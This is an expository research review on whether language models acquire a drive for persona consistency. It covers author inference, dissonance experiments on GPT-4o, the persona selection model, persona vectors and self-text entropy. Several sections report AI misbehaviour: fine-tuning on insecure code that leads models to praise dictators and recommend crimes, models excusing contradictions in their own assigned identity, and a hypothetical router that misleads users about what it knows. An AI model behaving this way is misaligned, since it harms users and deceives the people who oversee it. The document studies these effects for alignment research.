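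The model lacks quick feedback. An animal that moves into the shade feels it within moments, but when *Predictive Minds* appeared, developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and the effects of one generation's output mostly did not reach the next one's training. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier online essay based mainly on Kulveit's ideas, therefore calls the loop between action and perception open. It also concedes that GPT reduces its prediction error almost entirely by learning a better model of the text.

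Kulveit and colleagues expect models' outputs to feed back into training in one of three ways, which they order from loosest to tightest. A model's published output could enter the next model's training text, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model could update continuously on its own outputs and the replies. They expect that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions.

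*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next training run then reinforces the computation that produced the explanation, because the training text now contains it. The essay calls this part of its argument speculative and adds that none of it requires the model to have intentions. So the claim is weaker than the essay's title suggests, and it concerns future training rather than the training that produced existing base models.

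### Why fixed text gives no reward for predictability

The main objection is that the text used in pretraining is already written. The loss on a document depends on the document and the model's weights, and training changes only the weights. The model's predictions therefore cannot change the entropy of the text or make the rest of the document simpler.

Training on fixed text even penalises a model for favouring predictable continuations. Suppose that at some point in a story, human writers have a pirate begin a rambling tale 80% of the time and say "Arr, matey" 20% of the time. The next reply has an average loss of 2.0 if he rambles and 0.5 if he uses the stock phrase. A model that predicts the pirate's choices accurately will have a lower average loss than one that gives the stock phrase a probability of 60% because the reply after it is easier to predict.

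| Model | Probability of the stock phrase | Average loss on human text | Average loss on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts human writers accurately | 20% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Favours predictable text | 60% | 2.54 | 1.77 |

The model that favours predictable text would predict its own stories more easily. But training measures its loss on human text, which it predicts less well, so each training step pushes it back towards 20%. Predicting given text well is different from choosing text that is easy to predict, and here the two conflict.

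Generation doesn't reward a model for making later text predictable either. The weights stay fixed while the program samples tokens, and no step compares possible replies on that basis. Sampling from an accurate model at temperature 1 would produce the rambling tale 80% of the time, even though the text after the stock phrase would be easier to predict.

The objection does not rule out a consistency goal. Training responds only to a network's outputs, so it would not correct a network that predicts accurately in training but would steer the text whenever it could tell that its own tokens were being added to it. However, such a network would need to tell training from generation, and neither that ability nor the ability to steer would help it in pretraining, so there is no known reason for the goal to develop.

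### What would have to change

The objection assumes that the training text doesn't depend on the model. That assumption has become less safe as AI-written text spreads online, but training a model on its own text doesn't by itself reward predictability. Suppose a model writes pirate talk in 70% of its stories, and developers then train it further on a very large sample of those stories with the ordinary loss. Pirate talk also appears in 70% of the sample, so the training doesn't change how often the model writes it.

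The same holds for any text x that the model generates at temperature 1. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that raises log P(x). Averaged over everything the model might write, this direction is

Σ P(x) × gradient of log P(x) = Σ gradient of P(x) = gradient of 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to one. Training on one's own output is therefore neutral on average, much as sampling from an ideal predictor leaves its average belief unchanged.

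This kind of loop can still make text more uniform. If the stories are sampled at temperature 0.5, the share of pirate talk rises from 70% to 84%, 97% and 99.9% over three rounds of retraining. With small samples, the share changes at random until one style disappears. The model has only learned accurately from increasingly uniform text, but an observer might conclude that it had come to value its persona.

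Predictability becomes an objective only if training rewards the model for producing text that turns out to be predictable. Training would then reduce the average of −log P(x) over the model's own texts. This average is the model's entropy, which is lowest when the model always writes the same thing. Continuous learning would not necessarily have this effect. A model that updates on a user's reply with the ordinary loss learns to predict the reply from the conversation so far, but the update does not reward it for having written a message that made the reply easy to predict.

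Selection between whole models could reward a model for making its own text easier to predict. Suppose a company ran two chatbots and kept whichever had the lower prediction error on its own live conversations. This would favour a chatbot that drew users into predictable exchanges, even if every training step had treated the text as fixed. Reinforcement learning also rewards models for their outputs, but usually for something other than predictability, so whether it encourages a model to make its text predictable depends on the post-training.

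Kulveit's example of the mathematical explanation involves a different kind of selection, in which the explanation spreads because people find it useful enough to repeat. A surprising explanation might spread faster than a stock one, so a loop through the internet would favour text that people copy, whether or not it keeps a persona consistent.

If a model's own writing made up a growing share of the training text, its successors would also learn to recognise and continue its persona, as they do any other writer's. Kulveit and colleagues expect tighter feedback to increase self-awareness in a similar way. They compare a model to someone watching dozens of security cameras, who could find out which figure on the screens is them by waving a hand. Recognising its own text would strengthen carry-over, since the model would have a sharper prior for that author, but it would not by itself give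 the model a reason to prefer text that is easy to predict.

### Whether models prefer a coherent identity

*The Artificial Self* (2026) appears to offer direct evidence that models favour coherence. In one experiment, a model received an identity in its system prompt, such as its weights or a stable character, and rated how much it would like to switch to each of several alternatives. It gave by far the lowest ratings to a version of the weights identity with contradictory statements added. The paper attributes this to next-token prediction, which builds a model of the process that generates a text. It argues that a coherent identity makes that process easier to model.

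However, there was only one contradictory identity, and it appeared in the same list as its coherent version, which made the contradictions easy to notice. A follow-up experiment avoided both problems by using six identities, each in a coherent and a contradictory version, and never showing a model both versions in the same trial. It ran 4,200 trials on five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, and xAI's Grok 4.3.

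Every coherent identity still received a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But when models started with a contradictory identity, that identity often received the highest average rating. This happened in 36 of 48 combinations of a contradictory starting identity and a set of alternatives, and the starting identity ranked second in the other 12.

Much of this came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which always rated their own identity highest. GPT-4o explicitly noted a contradiction in only about 63 of its 840 answers. Grok criticised contradictions in other identities but described its own as consistent, though it was equally contradictory. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own prompt, but sometimes excused them as productive tensions or set them aside as deliberately inserted. The follow-up found no case of it making such excuses for an identity it did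 not have.

These results fit poorly with the explanation based on prediction. The model has to keep producing the words of the identity in the system prompt, so if it tended to make its own text easier to predict, it should be most likely to give up a contradictory identity when that identity is its own. Carry-over fits better, because a system prompt is strong evidence of who is speaking, and speakers tend to endorse their own account of themselves. Obedience would also fit, since the prompt tells the model what it is.

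The low ratings for other contradictory identities also have an ordinary explanation. People who assess a description usually mark it down for contradicting itself, and GPT-5.2 listed internal coherence among its criteria. A model that predicts what such an assessor would write, or that learned to assess carefully in post-training, would give low ratings even if it had no drive to make its own future text predictable.

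Logical coherence is also different from predictability. Andreas's toy encyclopedia included authors who believed contradictory propositions, and the network learned to imitate them too. A character who contradicts himself in the same three phrases is easier to predict than a coherent novelist. Neither experiment measured whether the contradictory identities led to higher-entropy text, so it is unclear whether avoiding them would have made prediction easier for the models.

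More importantly, all these models had been post-trained, so their ratings are statements by the Assistant, or by the Assistant with an assigned identity. A character's stated preference for consistency is no better evidence about the network than the pirate's apology for his lapse. Preference training could produce the same ratings if people favour answers that object to contradictions. To learn about pretraining, a researcher would have to run the earlier test for a consistency goal on base models, checking whether they choose continuations that lead to predictable text more often than human writers do.

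### Attitude change in GPT-4o

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance describes a human tendency that resembles a drive to be consistent. It holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and that they often relieve it by changing their beliefs. Someone who agrees to write an essay against their own view may afterwards hold that view less strongly. The change is typically larger if they believe they chose to write the essay, because someone who was ordered to write it can point to the order as their reason.

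Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested GPT-4o for the same pattern. They had it write an essay of about 600 words presenting Vladimir Putin as a good or a bad leader, or one about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it that an unrelated task was starting, asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", and had it rate Putin on four seven-point scales. In a first study of 150 conversations, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay.

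A second study, with 900 conversations, varied the apparent freedom of choice. In one version, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that they already had enough of one kind and needed more of the other. In the other version, they told it to write a particular kind and added "I insist". The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

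| Essay | Without a choice | With a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Putin is a good leader | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| The normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Putin is a bad leader | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Choice increased the shift in both directions. Lehr and colleagues had expected that offering a choice would have no effect if positive or negative words in the context merely made similar words more likely. They conclude that GPT-4o has developed a functional analogue of a human sense of self, but stress that this doesn't imply consciousness or the same mechanism as in people.

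The effects are large but hard to compare with those in people, because Lehr and colleagues express them in standard deviations, and 150 runs of one model probably vary much less than 150 people do. The raw ratings also shifted by more than a point in an early pilot study. When GPT-4o was given no choice, it rated Putin's leadership 5.2 out of 7 after a positive essay, 4.0 after the control and 2.9 after a negative one. Giving it a choice strengthened the effect of the negative essay but not that of the positive one. A few of the 12 pilots gave less clear support for an effect of choice.

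Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the shift doesn't require a self. They repeated the first study in three formats, each comparing essays the model wrote with essays the user supplied. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in every case, so the basic shift evidently doesn't depend on the model having written the text. A person would have no dissonance to resolve after reading somebody else's essay.

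Cummins and colleagues go further than this evidence when they argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from a user's, because both become part of the same context. But chat transcripts mark who is speaking, and in the earlier experiments with reckless advice, the same words had very different effects as answers and as quoted documents. Cummins and colleagues also repeated only the first study, in which the prompt always offers a choice, so their results don't explain the effect of choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

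Even if GPT-4o showed a true analogue of cognitive dissonance, that would not be a consistency goal in the sense used here. The ratings came after the essay and moved to match it, so the question is whether they moved further than the essay warrants. The researchers' requests largely determined which essay GPT-4o wrote, so it did not choose its essay to make its later ratings more predictable.

### Whether author inference predicts the effect of choice

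Inference about the author would also depend on choice, because an essay someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinions than one they had to write. Self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem proposed as an alternative to dissonance theory, similarly claims that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* explains that this process requires no distress, and that the theory seems to suit cases where a person's attitude is vague to begin with.

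A small calculation shows how much author inference can explain. Suppose the writer is equally likely to be an admirer or a critic of Putin, and that when the researchers ask for a positive essay but leave the choice open, 95% of admirers and 60% of critics write one. A positive essay then raises the probability that the writer is an admirer from 50% to 61%. If the researchers insist and everyone obeys, the probability stays at 50%, because admirers and critics are equally likely to write a positive essay.

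This simple form of author inference predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. It predicts no shift without a choice, but GPT-4o's shift without a choice was about three quarters as large as its shift with one. Lehr and colleagues note that such a large shift without a choice is unusual in people too.

The fit improves if the wording of the essay also counts as evidence. Suppose an admirer is three times as likely as a critic to write such a warm essay, whether or not it was assigned. The probability that the writer is an admirer then rises to 75% if the writer had no choice and to 83% if the writer had one, so the shift without a choice is 77% as large as the shift with one. This is close to the result, but only because the factor of three was chosen to match it.

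Author inference is also a doubtful factor for a chat model. An assistant writes favorable essays on request whatever its opinions, so the request should explain the essay, much as a user's request for plain English explains why a pirate character stops talking like a pirate. A model that correctly inferred that the Assistant was speaking should hardly have changed its ratings after being ordered to write the essay. Most of the shift therefore looks like it has another cause, perhaps a general influence of the essay's content. The part of the shift that author inference explains best is the extra amount seen when the model was given a choice.

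Lehr and colleagues considered another explanation, that GPT-4o simply wrote better essays when it had a choice. They had Claude 3.5 rate each essay's quality and estimate how good a leader its author thought Putin was. The leadership estimates were nearly the same with a choice as without, at 6.6 and 6.4 for positive essays and 1.2 and 1.1 for negative ones. Controlling for these estimates and the other ratings left the effect of choice almost unchanged. Better writing is therefore an unlikely cause, but the result does not rule out author inference. Claude judged only the essays, whereas GPT-4o's context also included the instructions, which on this account affect how much the same essay reveals about its author.

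A wish to please the researchers explains the effect of choice less well. One prompt ordered GPT-4o to write a positive essay and ended with "I insist", while the other remarked that more positive essays would be useful. The order suggests at least as strongly as the remark that the requester favours Putin, so a model trying to agree with the requester should have shifted at least as much after the order, but GPT-4o shifted less. The two prompts differ in several other ways, though. For example, only one mentions the essays already collected, so some unrelated feature of the wording could be responsible.

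Another set of simulations suggests that models don't always draw such inferences unprompted. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 2 played participants in three classic experiments on attitude change. In one, a participant finishes a boring task and then tells the next person that it was enjoyable. When Gemma 2 first answered a series of questions based on dissonance theory or self-perception theory, its characters changed their attitudes as people do. Without those questions, their attitudes didn't change in any condition.

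If prediction alone reliably produced self-perception, the version without extra steps should have shown some change. But the simulations differ from the test of GPT-4o in ways that could matter. Each character had a detailed set of memories, which may have outweighed a single act. Matyas and colleagues also adjusted the scenes by hand until the theory-based versions behaved stably.

A better test would combine the two designs used on GPT-4o. The model, the user or a stranger would write the essay, and the prompt would say whether the writer chose the position or was assigned it. If the model is inferring its own persona's views, choice should matter mainly for essays the model wrote. If choice matters just as much for a stranger's essay, the model may simply be giving more weight to opinions that seem sincere. Running the test on base models too, with the material laid out as an ordinary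 document, would help separate the effects of prediction from those of post-training.

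## What post-training adds

Chat models generally keep to an assigned persona better than base models. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scored how well generated text fitted an assigned personality, and tuned models beat their base counterparts on every measure. For internal consistency, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.60 out of 1, while the GPT models and Claude scored 0.71 to 0.75. The base models also followed instructions less well, which may explain part of the difference.

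Post-training can also make a model less responsive to its context. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that when a prompt contained a belief that contradicted the model's own knowledge, most base models went along with it at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions. One exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed 18.1% more often. Giving less weight to context should help a model keep its default persona but make an assigned one harder to keep. Tuned models are better at assigned personas too, so post-training must also change something else.

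### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model. They claim that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, they claim, then refines the network's model of one character, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character. On this view, a chat model still predicts what a character would write, but post-training has changed its predictions about that character.

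A stricter version treats fine-tuning as conditioning. Each training example, with a prompt x and a reply y, counts as evidence about who the Assistant is:

new P(character) ∝ old P(character) × P(y | x, character)

This is Bayes' rule again, except that the result goes into the weights and lasts beyond the conversation. There is a mathematical reason to expect some resemblance. Suppose a network gives every character a score and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way (by exponentiating and rescaling them). If only the scores can change, the direction in which a training step moves each one is

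change in score ∝ P(character | x, y) − P(character | x)

A training step on a response y raises the probability of the characters that y is evidence for, as Bayes' rule does. But the size of the change also depends on the learning rate, and a second pass through the same data counts the same evidence twice. Training a real network can also change how each character writes. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view, that post-training changes only the characters' probabilities, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

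Some results fit this account well. Training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to answer that the United States has 38 states, presumably because people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, which copying can't explain because the training included no examples of Pangolin's German replies.

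### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

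The persona selection model explains this as an inference about what sort of person would put a security hole into somebody's program without mentioning it. The numbers below are invented to show how the inference works.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing such code | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 97% | 0.1% | 12% | under 0.1% |
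| Careless programmer | 2% | 10% | 25% | 7% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 50% | 63% | 93% |

The malicious programmer would also give malicious advice about other subjects, so the bad behaviour spreads. However, the prediction depends on the third column, which nobody has measured. If careless programmers wrote such code as often as malicious ones, the malicious character's share could not exceed one third, however many examples the model saw. A rise from 1% to one third would still be large, so the theory's prediction is more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

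The same calculation explains inoculation prompting, in which developers rewrite the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. If the user requests insecure code and all three programmers comply equally often, the code is no evidence of which one is writing, so their probabilities stay the same. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way do not become broadly misaligned. However, the method may not remove the problem completely. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after inoculation prompting, the misalignment did not show up on general tests but still appeared on prompts resembling the training data.

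Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning uses a representation of the speaker that the model already has. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical replies under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the replies were the same, the differences in the model's activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects.

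Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour depends on a representation the model had before fine-tuning. But the removal stopped the model from learning even the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the experiment did not isolate what makes that behaviour spread. The directions also came from a model that had already undergone post-training, so the experiment does not show whether pretraining created them.

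Another of Nadaf's results is less favourable. People who write insecure code as course material are not malicious, so training on code presented that way should cause less misalignment than training on ordinary insecure code. In Nadaf's fine-tuned models, it caused slightly more, with 4.5% to 8.0% of answers misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for ordinary insecure code. The expected difference did appear in the first training step, which pushed the model somewhat further towards misaligned answers when the code was not presented as course material.

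The form of the training data also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on instructions and responses made from the same content did. This resembles the earlier result with reckless advice in Gemini's prompts, and the same explanation fits, since a document written by somebody else is weak evidence about the Assistant.

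Fine-tuning can also make a model play characters less consistently. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models play 100 personas and answer a questionnaire about moral values, with ten attempts at each question. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced the repeatability of the answers by 75% on average. Repeatability here is the inverse of the spread between attempts, so the spread roughly quadrupled. Fine-tuning on secure code reduced repeatability by 60%. If training had only made a malicious Assistant more probable, it should not have made the models worse at playing other people, and secure code should not have caused most of the drop.

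The misaligned character isn't always coherent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned AI systems. A defender of persona selection could say that training selected a hypocrite in the second case, but without separate evidence of hypocrisy, that explanation could fit almost any result.

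### Traits that form before post-training

If post-training selects a character, the base model should already contain the material for that character. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for it in copies of OLMo-3-7B saved throughout training. For each of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), they derived a steering direction from contrasting texts, much as in the earlier experiments with psychopaths and other characters. They extracted usable directions after only 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished chat model still brought out the traits, even though the directions changed considerably during the rest of pretraining.

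Instruction tuning made only the impolite direction less effective. The evil and sycophantic directions weakened when the developers trained the model on preferred and rejected replies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly it is expressed. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the chat model still responds to directions formed early, but it does not show that the Assistant's everyday politeness depends on them.

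Post-training also changes the strength of persona effects unevenly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured the effect on the model's answers. They compared seven pairs of models before and after post-training. The effects generally kept their direction, but their average size after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the original. In OLMo 3, instruction tuning strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. Preference training came much closer to scaling every effect equally.

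A character in the base model may have little influence until post-training draws on it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to build a desired persona into a model from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

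### From operating system to shoggoth

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. The views they consider range from the operating system view to the shoggoth view, named after an alien creature. In the operating system view, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters, and any goals belong to the characters. In the shoggoth view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them.

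A router falls between these possibilities. It is a simple mechanism that post-training might create for choosing among characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would mislead users even though neither character lies. It would also make the persona inconsistent, which an observer could easily miss because Alice and Bob might write in the same style.

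Post-training can make a model less consistent as well as more, sometimes producing behaviour that doesn't fit any sensible character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. Carry-over should have favoured "Yes", since the model had just written that the sum was right. Marks and colleagues attribute the mistake to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They suggest that the network was trying to portray an Assistant who both answers "No" to such questions and knows arithmetic. A simpler description is that a trained habit briefly outweighed the evidence in the text.

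Post-trained models often behave like base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat markers, it treated the request as part of a code file and continued the file. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a network that was always pursuing its own goals would presumably not stop when the markers were missing.

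Their coin-flip test is evidence for the opposite. In a text written as a user's message, the Assistant must calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice if a coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks, including versions that swapped heads and tails. The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

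A model that only predicted users' messages would have no reason to expect coin flips to land in the Assistant's favour, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to expect stories in which things go the Assistant's way. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters.

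The test is relevant to whether a model has a consistency goal because the word the model favours seems to depend on what would happen next in the conversation. But the model may not need to look ahead. Training that discourages harmful text could lower the probability of any word linked to a harmful task, including "tails". The preference also concerns the task rather than how predictable the conversation would be, since a refusal to help poison a city's water would probably be at least as predictable as an explanation of dice. The result therefore suggests that post-training can bias text towards preferred outcomes, but it provides no evidence that the model prefers consistency.

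### Confidence on a model's own text

The fifth premise of the persona argument is that a model treats its own output like any other text. G. and Lindsey (2026) tested something close to this in *From Simulation to Enaction* by measuring the entropy of models' predictions. They found that a post-trained model's entropy is three to four times lower when it continues its own text than when it continues other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats in its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to a choice among 5.7 equally likely tokens, while 0.02 nats means almost no choice.

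Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways besides who wrote them, so G. and Lindsey also compared replies to the same 20 questions from five chat models. Each model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. This can't be explained by one model writing text that was easy for all five to predict. Presenting the text as the Assistant's turn lowered the entropy further.

The base version of Llama showed no such gap, but it was reading the chat version's replies, not its own. OLMo 3 provides a better comparison, because G. and Lindsey had each stage of its 32-billion-parameter model read text that stage had generated.

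| Stage of OLMo 3 | Own text in the Assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference from other models' text | No clear difference |
| After instruction tuning | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| After preference training | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower entropy, with a wider gap | Lower entropy, with a wider gap |

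The fifth premise seems to hold for base models, at least by this measure, and to fail for post-trained ones. The effect also grows with model size, from essentially none in models with about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

The gap appeared before reinforcement learning, in stages that trained the model on examples and preferences collected in advance. A model therefore doesn't need to practise on its own output to become more confident when reading it. Kulveit may still be right that closing the loop between a model's output and its training would change how the model relates to its text.

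One possible cause is a mechanism that base models already have. G. and Lindsey let the base version of Llama continue web pages at several temperatures. As the text grew longer, the model's entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. A good predictor should behave somewhat like this, because low-temperature text contains unusually few surprises, which suggests a repetitive author whose next token is easier to predict. Each confident choice then makes the next one more confident, even though pretraining never rewarded the model for writing predictable text.

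To measure this, G. and Lindsey added one token at a time to a fixed text and fitted the change in entropy with

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

where H is the entropy before the token, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is how surprising the token was. At temperature 1, the average of S equals H. If a is 0.2 and β is zero, for example, a token twice as surprising as expected raises the entropy by 20%. The value of a was similar for base and chat models. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat, which means that the chat model became more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

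That difference may simply arise because the chat measurements came from the very start of a reply, where the first word often determines how the rest of the sentence will go. Other evidence for the mechanism is stronger. When G. and Lindsey pushed the model's activations towards those that normally follow a surprising token, its entropy rose, and when they pushed them the other way, it fell.

### Plans and prefilled replies

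Post-trained models also settle on a subject earlier. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight requests to think of something, such as a food, a sport or a philosopher, and generated 50 answers to each at temperature 1. For every request, the chat model chose the same thing far more often than the base model did. This does not contradict the experiments on hidden choices, because a model that nearly always picks the same food does not need to store its choice, just as the Hangman host who always chose "apple" did not.

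The researchers then prefilled the reply, writing its first few words themselves. For example, they began a reply with "Haggis is" after a request either to describe haggis or to think of any food. For all eight topics, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open-ended request. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a food narrowed an open question. The chat model's earlier prediction of a different topic seems to have kept lowering its confidence even after the reply had begun with haggis.

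The chat model could also report prefilling when a system prompt told it that prefilling happened half the time. To do this, it compared the reply with what the network had stored while reading the user's request. When G. and Lindsey replaced the stored information with information from a request that matched the prefilled words, the model stopped reporting the prefill in four of five subjects and reported it much less often in the fifth. This ability uses different parts of the network's activations from those that changed its entropy.

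Prefilling, in which a researcher writes part of a model's earlier replies, complicates tests of persona consistency. If the researcher inserts a slip into the replies of a model playing a pirate, there is no obvious reason to expect a base model to respond differently than it would to a slip it generated. A chat model, however, may be very unlikely to generate the inserted text itself, and its predictions of what comes next may become less certain as a result. It could then appear to lose the persona more easily, or return to it more readily, than it would after a spontaneous slip. Researchers can check for this by also collecting slips the model generated and comparing the replies that follow each kind.

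G. and Lindsey ran several of these experiments only on Llama, using simple questions. They did not test agents, whose contexts mix the model's own writing with files and the output of other software.

### The Assistant as a point of comparison

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion paper, examines which texts a model claims to have written. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played 22 personas, such as a librarian and a dragon, and wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each one. The model then read the summaries, either as one of these personas or as the default Assistant, and said whether it had written them.

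When answering as the Assistant, the model labeled its own summaries as its work with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88. The probability was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 for the pirate's. Summaries from the base model also received a similarly high probability, although they had not been written as the Assistant. The answers therefore depend more on whether a text sounds like something the Assistant could have written than on any record of having written it.

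The Assistant claimed to have written a persona's text less often the further the persona's activations were from its own (correlation −0.88). Claims were also less frequent the more the Assistant's entropy when reading the text exceeded the persona's (−0.81). The two measurements correlated with each other at 0.66. The model also read famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence with very low entropy but correctly denied writing them, so low entropy alone does not make it claim a text.

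The pattern changed when the model judged texts as a distinctive character. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries 97% of the time, but the dragon claimed the pirate's only 30% of the time. How easily the pirate could predict the dragon's text, compared with how easily the dragon could, did not explain such results. A comparison with the Assistant worked better:

advantage = entropy when the Assistant reads the text − entropy when the character reads it

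The character was more likely to claim the text when this advantage was larger. G. tried replacing the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best comparisons, and no other persona did as well. For characters who resembled the Assistant, neither the Assistant nor the base model was a good comparison.

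G. speculates that the model runs a rough Bayesian test. A character asked who wrote a text would weigh two hypotheses, itself and the Assistant, because the Assistant is the only alternative always available to the network. A smaller experiment fits this idea. When the model was given a pirate captain's reply under a prompt for a helpful assistant, it assigned the opening words a much lower probability than it did under the pirate prompt. The difference shrank over the next several dozen tokens, as it would if the text were gradually outweighing a strong prior for the Assistant.

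All these results come from one model, and most are correlations. G.'s predictions of each character's claims, based on the pattern in the other characters, had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual claims, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### A sharper character or a new relation to the text

G. and Lindsey interpret their findings as a shift from simulation to enaction. They think a post-trained model may come to embody the Assistant, recognise its own tokens as actions and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Such an agent could benefit from being more confident, because random sampling would disrupt its plans less.

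Author inference can explain much of the same evidence without this shift, provided that post-training makes the Assistant a very predictable author. In the example of two authors answering yes-or-no questions, a predictor has an entropy of 0.69 nats without information about the author, and 0.50 nats once it identifies author A with certainty. If training changes A to say Yes 99% of the time, identifying A lowers the entropy to 0.06 nats. The entropy would be higher for text by anyone else, and before the training, identifying A would have lowered it only a little. The default Assistant should also produce the lowest entropy of all the personas, because post-training concentrates on it, and G. and Lindsey found that it did.

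This explanation requires post-training to change how the character writes, not just to select a character the model could already produce. It also explains why a chat model's persona can be so steady at temperature 1. The model predicts little variation in the Assistant's text, and these predictions are accurate because the text is sampled from them. The model's high confidence on its own text is therefore not a sign of entrenchment, even if human writers would vary far more.

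Author inference explains other results less easily. It does not predict that a chat model will favour a particular side of a coin in a user's message, and it does not obviously predict that a model can compare a finished reply with the one it would have given. Still, neither result shows that the model treats its tokens as actions. A network can recognise its own writing only from the text and its processing of that text, so recognition is also an inference about authorship. To test for enaction, a researcher could train a second model to imitate the first one's style very closely, then label the same reply as coming from one or the other. It would be evidence for enaction if the label changed how the first model planned the rest of the conversation, beyond what the words themselves justified.

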